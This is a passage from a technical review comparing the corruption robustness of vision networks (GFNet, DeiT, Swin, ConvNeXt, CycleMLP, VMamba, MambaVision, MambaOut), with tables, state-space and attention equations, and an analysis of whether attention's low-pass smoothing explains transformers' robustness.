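| ResMLP-12 | 15 | 3.0 | 76.6 | 66.0 | 7.1 |

GFNet-S and DeiT-S perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. They have the same 14-by-14 grid of tokens, the same number of channels and nearly the same compute, so they differ less outside the mixer than DeiT-S and the Robust-ResNets do. The largest remaining difference is depth, with 19 blocks in GFNet-S and 12 in DeiT-S.

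Rao and colleagues trained GFNet with most of DeiT's recipe, but left out a running average of the network's weights, random erasing of image regions and repeated augmentation. These help DeiT but slightly reduced GFNet's accuracy. Each network therefore had a recipe that suited it, although random erasing could plausibly affect robustness as well as accuracy. With only one network of each kind, the 0.8-point difference in mCE is too small to favour either. The result still shows that a network with coarse patches and global reach can match DeiT-S on corrupted images without input-dependent mixing.

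DeiT-S is 4.6 points ahead on ImageNet-A, where CAFormer's lead over ConvFormer was also especially large. Input-dependence may help more with unusual scenes than with noise, blur or compression.

The comparison also suggests a different reason for the weakness of spatial MLPs. GFNet applies the same filter at every position, so what it learns about a pattern in one corner applies to the whole image, while a spatial MLP has to learn separate weights for each position. A spatial MLP also uses the same weights for all channels, whereas GFNet has a different filter for each. Either difference could make a spatial MLP harder to train well on ImageNet alone. However, the 12-point gap in mCE between ResMLP-12 and GFNet-S exaggerates the effect, because ResMLP-12 is smaller and less accurate on clean images. GFNet-XS would be a better match in size and compute, but Rao and colleagues report only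 its clean accuracy.

### Windowed attention against full attention

Swin-T uses input-dependent mixing within small windows, which shift from layer to layer so that information can spread. Zhou and colleagues compared it with DeiT-S, which attends over the whole image, and with ConvNeXt-T, which mixes locally with fixed weights.

| Network | Reach and weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Retention (%) |
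|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | local, input-dependent | 81.3 | 55.4 | 68.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | local, fixed | 82.1 | 59.1 | 72.0 |
| DeiT-S | global, input-dependent | 79.9 | 58.1 | 72.7 |

DeiT-S is 2.7 points more accurate than Swin-T on corrupted images, even though it is 1.4 points less accurate on clean ones and has fewer parameters. When Zhou and colleagues added their channel attention to both designs and trained them with DeiT's recipe, the version with full attention was still more accurate on corrupted images, at 61.7% against 59.4% for the version with windowed attention. Morrison and colleagues also found a lower corruption error for DeiT-S than for Swin-T, 47.8 against 50.7 on their scale.

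The evidence is mixed at the next size up. Zhou and colleagues report 62.7% on corrupted images for DeiT-B and 60.4% for Swin-B, but another table in the same paper lists 59.7% for DeiT-B. Morrison and colleagues found Swin-B clearly ahead, but their Swin-B was probably pretrained on a larger dataset, because its 84.9% accuracy on clean images is more than a point above the usual result for training on ImageNet alone.

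Zhou and colleagues attribute this weakness to restricting attention to windows. The softmax makes tokens compete for a fixed total of attention, which helps the network select the useful ones. If a window contains only background or noise, its tokens still receive all of that attention, and the network passes on irrelevant information. Full attention can give nearly all its weight to useful tokens elsewhere in the image.

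This is plausible, but patch size could also explain the result. Swin starts with 4-pixel patches and DeiT with 16-pixel ones, and 16-pixel patches lowered both clean accuracy and corruption error in Wang and colleagues' ResNets. Both measures also fall from Swin-T to DeiT-S, by no more than they did in the ResNets. A fair test of attention range would replace DeiT-S's global attention with windowed attention and keep its patch size the same.

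ConvNeXt-T's robustness is hard to explain by spatial reach alone. It has local filters and a four-stage design much like Swin's, yet it beats Swin-T by 3.7 points and DeiT-S by 1 point on corrupted images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that full attention still has an edge over modern CNNs, but the evidence for this in the comparison is a 0.7-point difference in retention.

The same three designs differ more in semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. On corrupted street scenes, the standard overlap score was 47.3 for Swin-T, 54.2 for ConvNeXt-T and 55.4 for DeiT-S. Swin-T is again well behind both, so its weakness may be specific to windowed attention rather than shared by all local mixers.

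CycleMLP, the network of Chen and colleagues, offers another comparison between fixed and input-dependent weights at local reach. Despite its name, it has no spatial MLP. Each channel takes its value from a slightly shifted position, and an ordinary channel layer then combines the channels:

$$X'_{i,j} = \sum_{c} X_{i+\delta_i(c),\;j+\delta_j(c),\;c}\;W_c + b$$

The shifts $\delta_i(c)$ and $\delta_j(c)$ cycle through a fixed list as $c$ runs over the channels. A block sums three versions, one reaching along a row of seven tokens, one along a column of seven, and one without shifts. The result is a sparse convolution with local reach and fixed weights.

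Chen and colleagues concluded that CycleMLP-S, with an mCE of 53.7, was more robust than both DeiT and Swin, but neither comparison is convincing. DeiT-S has an mCE of 54.6, so CycleMLP-S is only slightly more robust despite having more than twice the parameters and 3.1 points more clean accuracy. The mCE of 62.0 that Chen and colleagues list for "Swin-S" is probably mislabelled, because Yu and colleagues report the same score for the smaller Swin-T, while Zhou and colleagues measured 52.7 for Swin-S.

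With that correction, CycleMLP-S and Swin-S are well matched. Both have 50 million parameters, four stages, about 83% clean accuracy and almost the same compute, and their training recipes are similar. Their mCEs differ by one point, less than the difference between two laboratories' results for Swin-T. Input-dependent weights made no measurable difference to corruption error at local reach, as in the comparison of GFNet with DeiT-S at global reach.

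Wider reach may also make a network more likely to classify by shape. Morrison and colleagues measured how often networks classified by shape when a picture's shape and texture conflicted. The rate was 38% for DeiT-S and 37% for Mixer-B, which have global reach, but 25% for Swin-T and 26% for ResNet-50, which have local reach. Networks with more shape bias generally had lower corruption error. These four don't fit that trend well, since Swin-T relies on shape slightly less than ResNet-50 does but has a much lower corruption error, 50.7 against 65.5.

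### Changing only the width of the window

Park and Kim ran the most controlled test of spatial reach. They trained Vision Transformers on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs with DeiT-style augmentation, and compared attention over the full 8-by-8 token grid with attention limited to a 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 neighbourhood of each token, as in a convolution. All three versions used attention, so their weights depended on the input.

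On clean images, 5-by-5 attention was more accurate than full attention and about as accurate as 3-by-3. It also fitted the training images better than full attention did, so overfitting alone does not explain full attention's lower accuracy. Park and Kim concluded that the key property of attention is its dependence on the input, which they call data specificity, and that long reach makes training harder. As further support, they noted that MLP-Mixer performs worse than Vision Transformers.

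In Park and Kim's test on CIFAR-100-C, the 5-by-5 version was significantly more robust than the 3-by-3 version, although the two were about equally accurate on clean images. They don't report the size of the difference or how full attention did on the corrupted images, so robustness might keep improving until the window covers the whole grid, or stop improving well before that. A 5-by-5 neighbourhood covers 39% of an 8-by-8 grid, but only 13% of DeiT's 14-by-14 grid.

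## State-space layers in place of attention

In a state-space layer, as in full self-attention, distant tokens can influence each other and the mixing weights depend on the image. Attention compares every pair of tokens directly, but a state-space layer processes the tokens one at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. If these shared properties explain attention's robustness, networks built on Mamba, the best-known state-space layer, should withstand corruption about as well as transformers.

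State-space layers can generally replace attention without making a network less robust to image corruptions. VMamba, a vision network built from such layers, makes clearly fewer errors on corrupted images than Swin and about as many as DeiT. It is less clear whether the state-space layer is responsible, because Mamba blocks also contain convolution and gating.

### How a Mamba layer mixes tokens

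The layer first arranges the tokens in a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_L$. Each channel then carries a state $h$, a short list of numbers that it updates at every token:

$$h_t = \overline{A}_t\,h_{t-1} + \overline{B}_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

$\overline{A}_t$ fades the old state, $\overline{B}_t$ writes the new token into it, and $C_t$ reads out the result $y_t$. The fading and writing depend on a learned matrix $A$, a step size $\Delta_t$ and a vector $B_t$:

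$$\overline{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \overline{B}_t = (\Delta_t A)^{-1}\big(\exp(\Delta_t A) - I\big)\,\Delta_t B_t$$

Mamba keeps $A$ the same for every image but computes $B$, $C$ and the step size $\Delta$ from the tokens. Earlier state-space models kept all four constant. A small $\Delta$ leaves the state almost unchanged, while a large one replaces most of it with the current token, so the layer can skip one token and store the next.

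Writing out the recurrence gives the weight of token $s$ in the output for token $t$:

$$M_{t,s} = C_t\,\overline{A}_t\,\overline{A}_{t-1}\cdots\overline{A}_{s+1}\,\overline{B}_s \quad \text{for } s \le t, \qquad M_{t,s} = 0 \quad \text{for } s > t$$

This is a table of mixing weights like the one in attention, with $C_t$ in the role of the query and $B_s$ in the role of the key. However, the old state fades a little at every step, and no token receives anything from later ones. *MambaOut* (Yu and Wang, 2024) also points out that a state of fixed size must lose information, whereas attention keeps the keys and values of all tokens. But the computation needed for a scan grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

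An image has no natural reading order, so VMamba scans it four times, in both directions along the rows and along the columns. Combining the scans lets every token receive information from all sides. The column scans also shorten the path between vertical neighbours. On a 14-by-14 grid, a token's upper neighbour is 14 steps away in a row scan but one step away in a column scan. If the state kept 90% of its content at each step, only 23% of that neighbour's contribution would survive the 14 steps.

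A layer with global reach can therefore still draw mostly on nearby tokens. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) measured this in MambaVision-T, a hybrid of convolution, Mamba layers and attention whose Mamba layers scan in one direction only. On its 14-by-14 grid, the Mamba layers drew information from an average distance of 1.9 to 3.4 tokens, compared with 6.0 to 7.3 for the attention layers. The Mamba layers also reached two to four times as far along the rows as along the columns, while attention reached about equally far both ways.

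### VMamba, Swin and DeiT on ImageNet-C

In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) tested VMamba on 19 corruption types, the standard 15 plus the four extras. They label the scores mCE but don't name a reference network. Their score for DeiT-S, 41.2, is close to the plain average error of 42.8 that Bai and colleagues found, so their scores are probably plain averages too. The retention figures below assume this.

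| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on ImageNet-C | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 45.9 | 66.6 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 41.2 | 73.7 |
| VMamba-T | 82.2 | 40.0 | 73.0 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 41.0 | 70.9 |
| VMamba-S | 83.5 | 35.5 | 77.2 |
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 40.2 | 71.6 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 36.7 | 77.4 |
| VMamba-B | 83.2 | 35.7 | 77.3 |
| VMamba-B* (second version) | 83.7 | 35.0 | 77.7 |

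VMamba-T and VMamba-S beat the Swin networks of the same size by 5.9 and 5.5 points. At the base size, Du and colleagues instead emphasise the comparison with the best transformer, DeiT-B, which VMamba beats by only 1.0 to 1.7 points. They conclude that VMamba's robustness to corruption scales poorly.

That conclusion depends partly on switching the transformer used for comparison. VMamba-B still leads Swin-B by 4.5 points, and the lead over DeiT was already small at the smallest size, where VMamba-T beats DeiT-S by 1.2 points. VMamba does stop improving between the small and base sizes, but its clean accuracy stops improving too. The clearest case of a base-size VMamba losing to a transformer is on ImageNet-A, where VMamba-B classifies 35.4% of the images correctly and Swin-B 36.0%.

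VMamba and DeiT retain almost the same share of their clean accuracy, so VMamba's small lead on corrupted images is about what one would expect from its higher clean accuracy. Its large lead over Swin may be due more to Swin's weakness than to VMamba's strength, since Swin also did worse than ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

VMamba's retention matches DeiT's, even though VMamba shrinks its grid in stages, as Swin does, and so doesn't have DeiT's coarse patches throughout. Something else in the network must make up for that. It need not be a state-space layer, because ConvNeXt-T's retention is also close to that of DeiT-S.

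### ConvNeXt and MambaVision

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) includes ConvNeXt in its comparison. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues used a newer version of VMamba and the same 19 corruption types, but they tested on 5,000 images and divided each error by ResNet-50's, so that ResNet-50 scores 100. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with those of Du and colleagues or with the usual mCE.

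| Size | VMamba | MambaVision (recomputed) | ConvNeXt | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 65.1 | 73.5 | 67.6 | 77.9 | 153.7 |
| Small | 53.1 | 67.3 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 79.3 |
| Base | 53.8 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 65.0 | 42.3 |

Malik and colleagues list 66.6, 50.5 and 49.6 for MambaVision, but these figures don't match the averages in the table above, which are calculated from its errors on the individual corruption types. For the tiny model, the listed figure equals the average without the four kinds of noise, on which MambaVision does poorly. They describe MambaVision-S as significantly better than the other small networks, but by the recomputed averages it is worse than all of them except ViT-S.

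The test images also seem unusually easy. In the same paper's tests with missing patches, which use 5,000 validation images, ResNet-50 classifies 96.7% of the intact images correctly, about 20 points more than usual. If the corruption test used the same images, that would explain ViT-T's strange score. ViT-T's accuracy on the full validation set is 75.4%, close to that of an ordinary ResNet-50, but it misclassifies 7.7% of these easy images, while ResNet-50 misclassifies 3.3%. Dividing by such small error rates greatly exaggerates differences on mild corruptions.

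Even so, the two studies agree fairly well on VMamba and Swin. VMamba's score is 11 to 13% lower than Swin's in one study and 16 to 17% lower in the other. VMamba also beats ConvNeXt at all three sizes, by 2.5 to 6.4 points. The base-size comparison is the most useful because both networks classify 83.8% of clean images correctly, and VMamba still leads by 3.2 points. This is the best sign in these results that VMamba has an advantage over ordinary convolution, although the two networks differ in much more than the state-space layer. ViT-B has the lowest score of all, but Malik and colleagues note that it benefited from pre-training on ImageNet-21K.

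VMamba's advantage was larger in tasks that need a detailed map of the image. VMamba-T outperformed the larger Swin-S under most corruptions in both object detection and pixel labelling. VMamba also performed better on the undamaged images, so these results don't establish that corruption reduces its performance less.

### Removing information along the scan

A network that passes information along a scan might be especially vulnerable to gaps in that scan. Malik and colleagues tested this by deleting pixels from each patch, with the share of deleted pixels rising steadily along one of the four scan directions. In a second version the share peaked halfway along the scan, and in a third they removed whole patches in scan order.

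VMamba and ConvNeXt withstood this best in all four directions, ahead of MambaVision, Swin and ViT, though the paper reports the results only as charts. The results don't suggest that the scan is a weakness, but they aren't evidence that it helps either, because ConvNeXt has no scan and did about as well. VMamba also reads the image in opposite directions, so the patches that come last in one scan come first in another. Isolating the effect of scan order would require deleting the same number of pixels in a random order and comparing the losses.

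Removing pieces at random gives a less favourable picture of VMamba. The table shows accuracy after half of the image is gone. (The published table has ten rows for removal rates of 10% to 90%. Its first row is practically identical for every piece size, so it must refer to intact images, and the sixth row to 50%.)

| Removed pieces | VMamba-T | MambaVision-T | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
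| 16-pixel patches | 86.5 | 61.8 | 91.1 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| 8-pixel patches | 43.1 | 13.7 | 85.4 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Single pixels | 32.6 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.1 | 23.2 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that state-space networks are the most robust overall to missing patches and that Swin is better only in extreme cases. Their results for the tiny models don't support this, since Swin-T beats VMamba-T at every removal rate for both patch sizes. VMamba-T is ahead only when single pixels are removed or, narrowly, when the missing patches come from the main object (91.0% against 90.2% with half of the foreground patches removed).

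Du and colleagues found the same reversal, with Swin far better than VMamba when patches were missing and far worse when pixels were missing. They attribute VMamba's trouble with patches to its scan, since a missing patch breaks the chain through which the state carries information. VMamba also did worse when the same number of missing pixels was spread over the whole image, and they suggest that small errors accumulate in the state from step to step.

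ConvNeXt-T casts doubt on both explanations, because it has no running state yet also does worse than Swin when patches are missing and better when single pixels are missing. Every network in the table does worse with half its pixels missing than with half its 16-pixel patches missing, and the drop is largest for Swin-T (72 points, against 54 for VMamba-T). Scattered missing pixels leave almost no patch intact, which would harm any network. Swin seems to be the unusual case, since missing 8-pixel patches barely affect it.

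The two studies partly disagree about shuffled images. Du and colleagues cut each image into a grid, rearranged the pieces, and found that VMamba lost more accuracy than Swin. They attribute this to the scan order, which is the main way the network learns where patches belong. Malik and colleagues found that VMamba-T did slightly better than Swin-T with 16 pieces (91.7% to 90.7%), but worse with 64 (73.7% to 76.6%) and much worse with 256. Different versions of VMamba may explain some of the disagreement.

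### Convolution and gating in the same block

A Mamba block has three parts that could make it robust. With $X'$ for the normalised tokens, Yu and Wang write the block as

$$Y = X + \big(\text{TokenMixer}(X'W_1) \odot \sigma(X'W_2)\big)W_3$$

The factor $\sigma(X'W_2)$ is the gate. It multiplies the mixed tokens entry by entry, and so strengthens or weakens each one according to its own content. The token mixer itself applies a convolution and then the state-space scan:

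$$\text{TokenMixer}_{\text{Mamba}}(Z) = \text{SSM}\big(\sigma(\text{Conv}(Z))\big)$$

Leaving out the scan gives a gated convolutional block, with $\text{TokenMixer}(Z) = \text{Conv}(Z)$. Yu and Wang built the MambaOut family of networks from such blocks. On clean ImageNet, MambaOut-Small reached 84.1%, compared with 83.5% for VMamba-S and 83.7% for LocalVMamba-S, the best Mamba network of similar size in their comparison. These results show that competitive accuracy doesn't require the scan, although they don't isolate the effect of removing it, because MambaOut also has its own layout and 7-by-7 filters.

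Yu and Wang argue that classification gains little from the scan because its sequences are short. For $L$ tokens and $D$ channels, a transformer block needs about

$$24D^2L + 4DL^2$$

operations. The second term, which grows with the square of the number of tokens, becomes the larger one only when $L > 6D$. For 384 channels that means more than 2,304 tokens, but an ImageNet image usually has 196. They also found that a Vision Transformer becomes less accurate if each token may attend only to earlier ones, as in a scan.

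The scan did seem to help in object detection and pixel labelling, which involve about 4,000 tokens. A detector scored 46.5 on the standard precision measure with VMamba-T and 45.1 with MambaOut-Tiny. Malik and colleagues also found VMamba strong on corrupted images in these two tasks, so a benefit from the state-space layer may be easier to find there than in classification.

Yu and Wang compared the networks on clean images, so we can't tell from their results whether the scan improves robustness. Testing MambaOut and VMamba with the same ImageNet-C pipeline would be much more informative, particularly if both used the same stem and filter sizes.

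### Freezing the scan inside MambaVision

Kousar and Zia altered the state-space layers inside trained networks. MambaVision-T has six Mamba layers and six attention layers. Replacing the outputs of all the Mamba layers with their average values lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points, while doing the same to the attention layers lowered it by 20.6 points. The attention layers always come last in their stage, where the network may be more sensitive to any change, so the larger drop doesn't prove that attention contributes more.

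They then kept the scan but stopped it from adapting to the image by replacing $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ at each position in the sequence with their averages over 256 images. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, or 20% of what the network had lost without its Mamba layers. The share was 32% in MambaVision-S and 28% in MambaVision-B. So on clean images, most of the Mamba layers' contribution doesn't depend on adapting the mixing to the image.

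When they also made $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ the same at every position, the scan became an ordinary convolution along the sequence. Without the token indices, the weight on a token $k$ steps earlier is

$$K_k = C\,\overline{A}^{\,k}\,\overline{B}$$

This version lost 1.1 points. It lost another 1.4 to 1.6 points when the filter was shortened to its first 32 weights, so the filter's long tail matters even though most of the weight is on nearby positions. The frozen layer resembles the fixed global filter of GFNet, which was as robust as DeiT-S.

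Kousar and Zia did not repeat the freezing experiment on corrupted images, where adapting to the image might matter more. They did remove single layers under four corruptions of medium severity, using 10,000 images. Removing a layer disturbs the network's signal, and any disturbance of that size might do harm, so as a control they added the same disturbance with its channels shuffled. Shuffling keeps the disturbance's size but destroys its relation to what the layer computed.

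Under Gaussian noise, removing the first Mamba layer lowered the score by 4.1 points more than the shuffled disturbance did, and removing two other early Mamba layers had smaller effects of the same kind. These layers appear to help against noise. However, removing the first Mamba layer was less harmful than the shuffled disturbance under JPEG compression and defocus blur, so the benefit doesn't extend to all corruptions. These Mamba layers also come before all the attention layers, and a layer of another type in the same position might help just as much.

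### Other recurrent backbones in 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons mostly use natural changes in images instead of artificial corruptions. *CLIMP* (2026) describes Mamba image encoders that learn from captioned images, as CLIP does. The best of them averaged 35.2% accuracy on five altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, 2.0 points more than the best transformer. The transformer was one or two points ahead on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The five sets don't include ImageNet-C.

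*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compares Mamba with linear attention, which drops the softmax so that it, like Mamba, can store past tokens in a fixed-size state. All the networks learned from unlabeled images. On five variants of ImageNet, again without ImageNet-C, ordinary attention did best, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. The paper attributes this order to the richer mixing tables that the better mixers can form. A simpler explanation is clean accuracy, which follows the same order at 78.2% for ordinary attention (ViT-B), 76.7% for Mamba and 74.7% for linear attention. Mamba outperformed linear attention with less than half as many parameters as either of the other networks.

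Mamba also has a fixed-size memory, so that alone can't explain linear attention's weakness. Training conditions also matter. *Your Attention Matters* (2025) reports that a Vision Transformer with linear attention can fail completely when trained on corrupted data.

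## Whether attention helps because it smooths features

One common explanation of transformers' robustness is that self-attention smooths the feature map. Each token receives an average over many tokens, which weakens rapid variation from one token to the next. Noise adds a lot of rapid variation, while the broad layout of a photograph changes slowly, so averaging should remove more of the noise than of the picture. Such an operation is a low-pass filter, which keeps low frequencies (slow changes across the image) and weakens high ones (fine detail).

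Attention layers tend to smooth features, but this probably explains only part of the robustness gap. Adding blur to a conventionally trained ResNet-50 closes only about a quarter of its robustness gap to DeiT-S. Some other networks are as robust as DeiT-S even though nothing forces their token mixers to smooth features.

### Attention as an average

The softmax gives each token positive weights that add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Suppose two tokens have the values 5 and 1, and each gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other a weight of 0.3:

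$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.8\\ 2.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean stays at 3, but the difference between the tokens shrinks from 4 to 1.6, or 0.4 of its size. After five rounds with the same weights, it is about 0.04. (The mean stays the same only because the two tokens use mirrored weights. If the second token weighted both equally, the outputs would be 3.8 and 3.0.)

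Convolution doesn't have to smooth features, because its weights can be negative. A filter that doubles each token's value and subtracts its neighbour's turns 5 and 1 into 9 and −3, tripling their difference.

Smoothing shrinks differences whether they come from noise or from the picture. If each value carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, an average with weights $a_j$ has noise of variance

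$$\sigma^2\sum_j a_j^2$$

Averaging two tokens with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a noise variance of $0.58\,\sigma^2$. If both tokens show the same sky, the average keeps the sky and reduces the typical size of the noise by about a quarter. If one token shows sky and the other a bird, the difference between them and the noise in that difference both shrink to 0.4 of their original size, so the bird is no easier to tell from the sky.

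Averaging tokens helps most when they have similar content. Attention can give such tokens more weight because it computes its weights from the image, whereas a fixed blur relies on neighbouring positions usually having similar content.

### The low-pass theorem and its limits

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a general version of this result. They split a channel $z$, which has one number per token, into its mean, $\text{DC}[z]$, and everything else, $\text{HC}[z]$. For an attention matrix $A=\text{softmax}(P)$ with any scores $P$, and almost any $z$,

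$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert \text{HC}[A^t z]\rVert}{\lVert \text{DC}[A^t z]\rVert}=0$$

If the network applies the same attention matrix $A$ repeatedly, all tokens end up with the same value. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, because $A$ has positive entries and each of its rows adds up to one. A constant feature map stays unchanged, while every other pattern fades. The product of several different attention matrices also has positive entries and rows that add up to one, so applying it repeatedly has the same effect.

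Wang, Zheng and colleagues weren't trying to explain robustness. They wanted to know why very deep Vision Transformers stop improving, and they treated smoothing as a defect. Their remedy, AttnScale, splits the attention matrix into a plain average over all $n$ tokens and a remainder, and learns how much to amplify the remainder:

$$\hat{A}=\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}+(1+\omega)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)$$

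Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\omega$ is a number learned for each attention head. In the two-token example, $\omega=1$ changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, so attention keeps 0.8 of the difference between the tokens instead of 0.4. AttnScale and a companion method improved DeiT's accuracy by up to 1.1 points. Comparing DeiT with and without AttnScale on ImageNet-C would test the smoothing explanation fairly directly, because the rest of the network could stay the same.

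The theorem supports that explanation less than it may seem to. In the theorem, "high-frequency" means everything except the mean, including the broad layout of the scene. The theorem would still hold if someone shuffled the tokens, so it can't show that attention removes fine detail faster than large shapes.

A single attention layer does not always reduce the variation between tokens. Suppose one token out of ten has the value 10 and the others have 0, which gives a variance of 9. If five tokens put a weight of 0.9 on the outlier and the other five put a weight of 0.1 on it, the outputs are five 9s and five 1s. The variance rises to 16 because attention has copied most of the outlier's value to half the tokens.

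Wang, Zheng and colleagues also give a bound for one layer. If $\alpha$ is the largest absolute score in $P$ and $W_V$ is the value matrix, then

$$\lVert \text{HC}[\text{SA}(X)]\rVert_F\le\sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\lVert W_V\rVert_2\;\lVert \text{HC}[X]\rVert_F$$

where $\text{SA}(X)=AXW_V$ is the output of the layer. The square root is never smaller than 1, so the bound guarantees a reduction only if the value matrix itself shrinks its input enough. With 196 tokens and scores between −1 and 1, the square root is about 2.7. The bound is loose, however. When all scores are equal, attention removes every difference between the tokens, but the square root is still 1.

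Real transformer blocks also have residual connections and channel MLPs. In the two-token example, adding the input back gives 5 + 3.8 = 8.8 and 1 + 2.2 = 3.2. The difference grows from 4 to 5.6 but shrinks relative to the mean. The learned matrices can also reverse the smoothing, in the same way that photo editors sharpen an image by subtracting a blurred copy. If the matrices multiply the average by −0.5, the outputs are 5 − 1.9 = 3.1 and 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and the difference rises from 1.3 to 2.1 times the mean.

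Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections and channel MLPs can keep variation from disappearing, but argue that both amplify low and high frequencies equally and so can only slow the smoothing. Measurements on trained networks contradict this for the channel MLP.

### Fourier and variance measurements

Park and Kim applied a Fourier transform to the feature maps inside trained networks. After each layer, they compared the strength of the fastest wave, which alternates from one token to the next, with that of the constant part:

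$$\Delta\log\text{amplitude}=\log\lvert\text{amplitude at }\pi\rvert-\log\lvert\text{amplitude at }0\rvert$$

A fall in this number means the layer made the feature map smoother. In a Vision Transformer (ViT) on ImageNet, the attention layers almost always lowered it and the channel MLPs raised it. The same was generally true of Swin and PiT, a transformer that shrinks its token grid in stages. Across the whole network, fine variation tended to fall in the ViT and rise in ResNet. Park and Kim concluded that attention is a low-pass filter and convolution is a high-pass filter.

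Attention strengthened fine variation only in the first layers of the ViT. This may be because these layers subtract an average, as in the sharpening example, but the measurements don't show the mechanism.

A channel MLP transforms each token separately, but this can still change the fine variation between tokens. If the values rise gently along a row of tokens, a sharp threshold turns the slope into a step, which contains high frequencies that the slope did not. Channel MLPs therefore amplify some frequencies more than others, and they restore some of the variation that attention removes.

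This also makes "high-pass" a doubtful description of convolution. A 3-by-3 filter with nine equal weights blurs its input. The measurements are of trained ResNets, which also have many activation functions that can add fine variation on their own.

Park and Kim also measured how much the feature map varies from point to point. Attention layers tended to lower this variance, while convolutions in ResNet and channel MLPs in the ViT raised it. In the third stage of Swin, however, attention limited the growth in variance only at the beginning. Lower variance fits the idea that attention averages out noise, but the images were uncorrupted, so some of the lost variation was presumably useful content.

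*What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) suggests that the strongest smoothing may happen in the last layer. A standard Vision Transformer classifies images using one extra token, the class token. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues took ViT-B/16's trained classifier for this token and applied it to each patch token instead, without further training. Accuracy averaged 75.8% across the patch positions, compared with 84.2% for the normal network. After the last layer, almost any patch token therefore contains enough information to classify the whole image, whereas in earlier layers the tokens still describe their own part of it.

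Ghiasi and colleagues compare this last attention layer, where attention smooths most, to average pooling. ResNets also end with global average pooling, which averages all positions before classification, so smoothing in this layer is unlikely to explain much of the transformer's advantage.

### Noise and detail at different frequencies

If attention filters out high frequencies, transformers should cope especially well with high-frequency noise. Park and Kim tested this by adding noise from one narrow frequency band at a time:

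$$x_{\text{noise}}=x+\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta)\odot M\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is random noise, $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the mask $M$ keeps only the chosen band. ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and ViT to low-frequency noise, as the smoothing explanation predicts. The accuracy losses appear only in a chart.

In an earlier study, *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, Park and Kim (2021) found that ResNet-50 was particularly vulnerable to noise that repeats about every six or seven pixels, but coped better with noise that repeats about every three. They suggest that the network's 3-by-3 filters average out the finer noise, which would mean that convolution also smooths at the finest scale.

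The length of these waves makes it doubtful that attention explains the ViT's result. If the ViT used 16-pixel patches, as is usual on ImageNet, each patch held more than two full cycles of the noise that harmed ResNet most. The patch stem could have removed much of this noise before it reached any attention layer. The shortest wave that the token grid can represent is 32 pixels long. Kim and colleagues' 2025 analysis supports this explanation by showing how a wide stem filter averages away pixel noise. Attention may still reduce any noise that remains in the tokens, but comparing ResNet with ViT can't separate the two effects. A ResNet with a 16-pixel patch stem would be a more useful comparison.

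Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) removed frequencies instead of adding noise. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, they filtered the ImageNet validation images to keep only low or only high frequencies, then compared ViT-B with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained with the same image augmentations. ViT-B was the most accurate of the three on intact images (82.0%, against 79.8% and 81.6%) and on images with only low frequencies, but the least accurate on images with only high frequencies.

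Ghiasi and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed high frequencies, with accuracy falling steeply for ResNets and much less for ViTs. Their comparison is less controlled because they used public models from different sources, and differences in training could also have affected which frequencies the networks rely on.

In both tests, the ViTs depended less on fine detail than the ResNets did. That could help with blur, which removes detail. Whether it helps with noise is less clear, because a network can ignore fine detail and still do worse when noise disturbs the patterns it does use.

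The tests don't show that attention causes the difference either. Bai, Yuan and colleagues found that Swin-B was about as accurate as ViT-B on low frequencies but more accurate on high ones. Both networks mix tokens by attention, so something else must affect how well a network uses detail. Swin's finer patches, multi-stage design and narrow attention windows are likely candidates.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues then trained transformers to use high frequencies better. Their method, HAT, slightly perturbs the training images to raise the network's error. Most of the perturbations' energy is at high frequencies. The network trains on the original and perturbed images for 200 epochs, then normally for 100 more.

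If transformers were robust because they neglect fine detail, this training should have made them more fragile. Instead, ViT-B became better at classifying high-frequency images and its mCE fell from 46.4 to 42.2. The mCE fell in all eight networks they tested, by 3.1 to 4.8 points:

| Network | mCE, normal training | mCE with HAT | ImageNet-A accuracy, normal and HAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 70.0 | 66.8 | 7.7 and 7.3 |
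| ViT-S | 53.3 | 49.7 | 18.5 and 23.1 |
| ViT-B | 46.4 | 42.2 | 25.3 and 30.6 |
| Swin-T | 58.0 | 53.9 | 22.1 and 25.7 |
| Swin-S | 51.8 | 48.6 | 32.7 and 34.6 |
| Swin-B | 51.7 | 46.9 | 35.8 and 40.0 |
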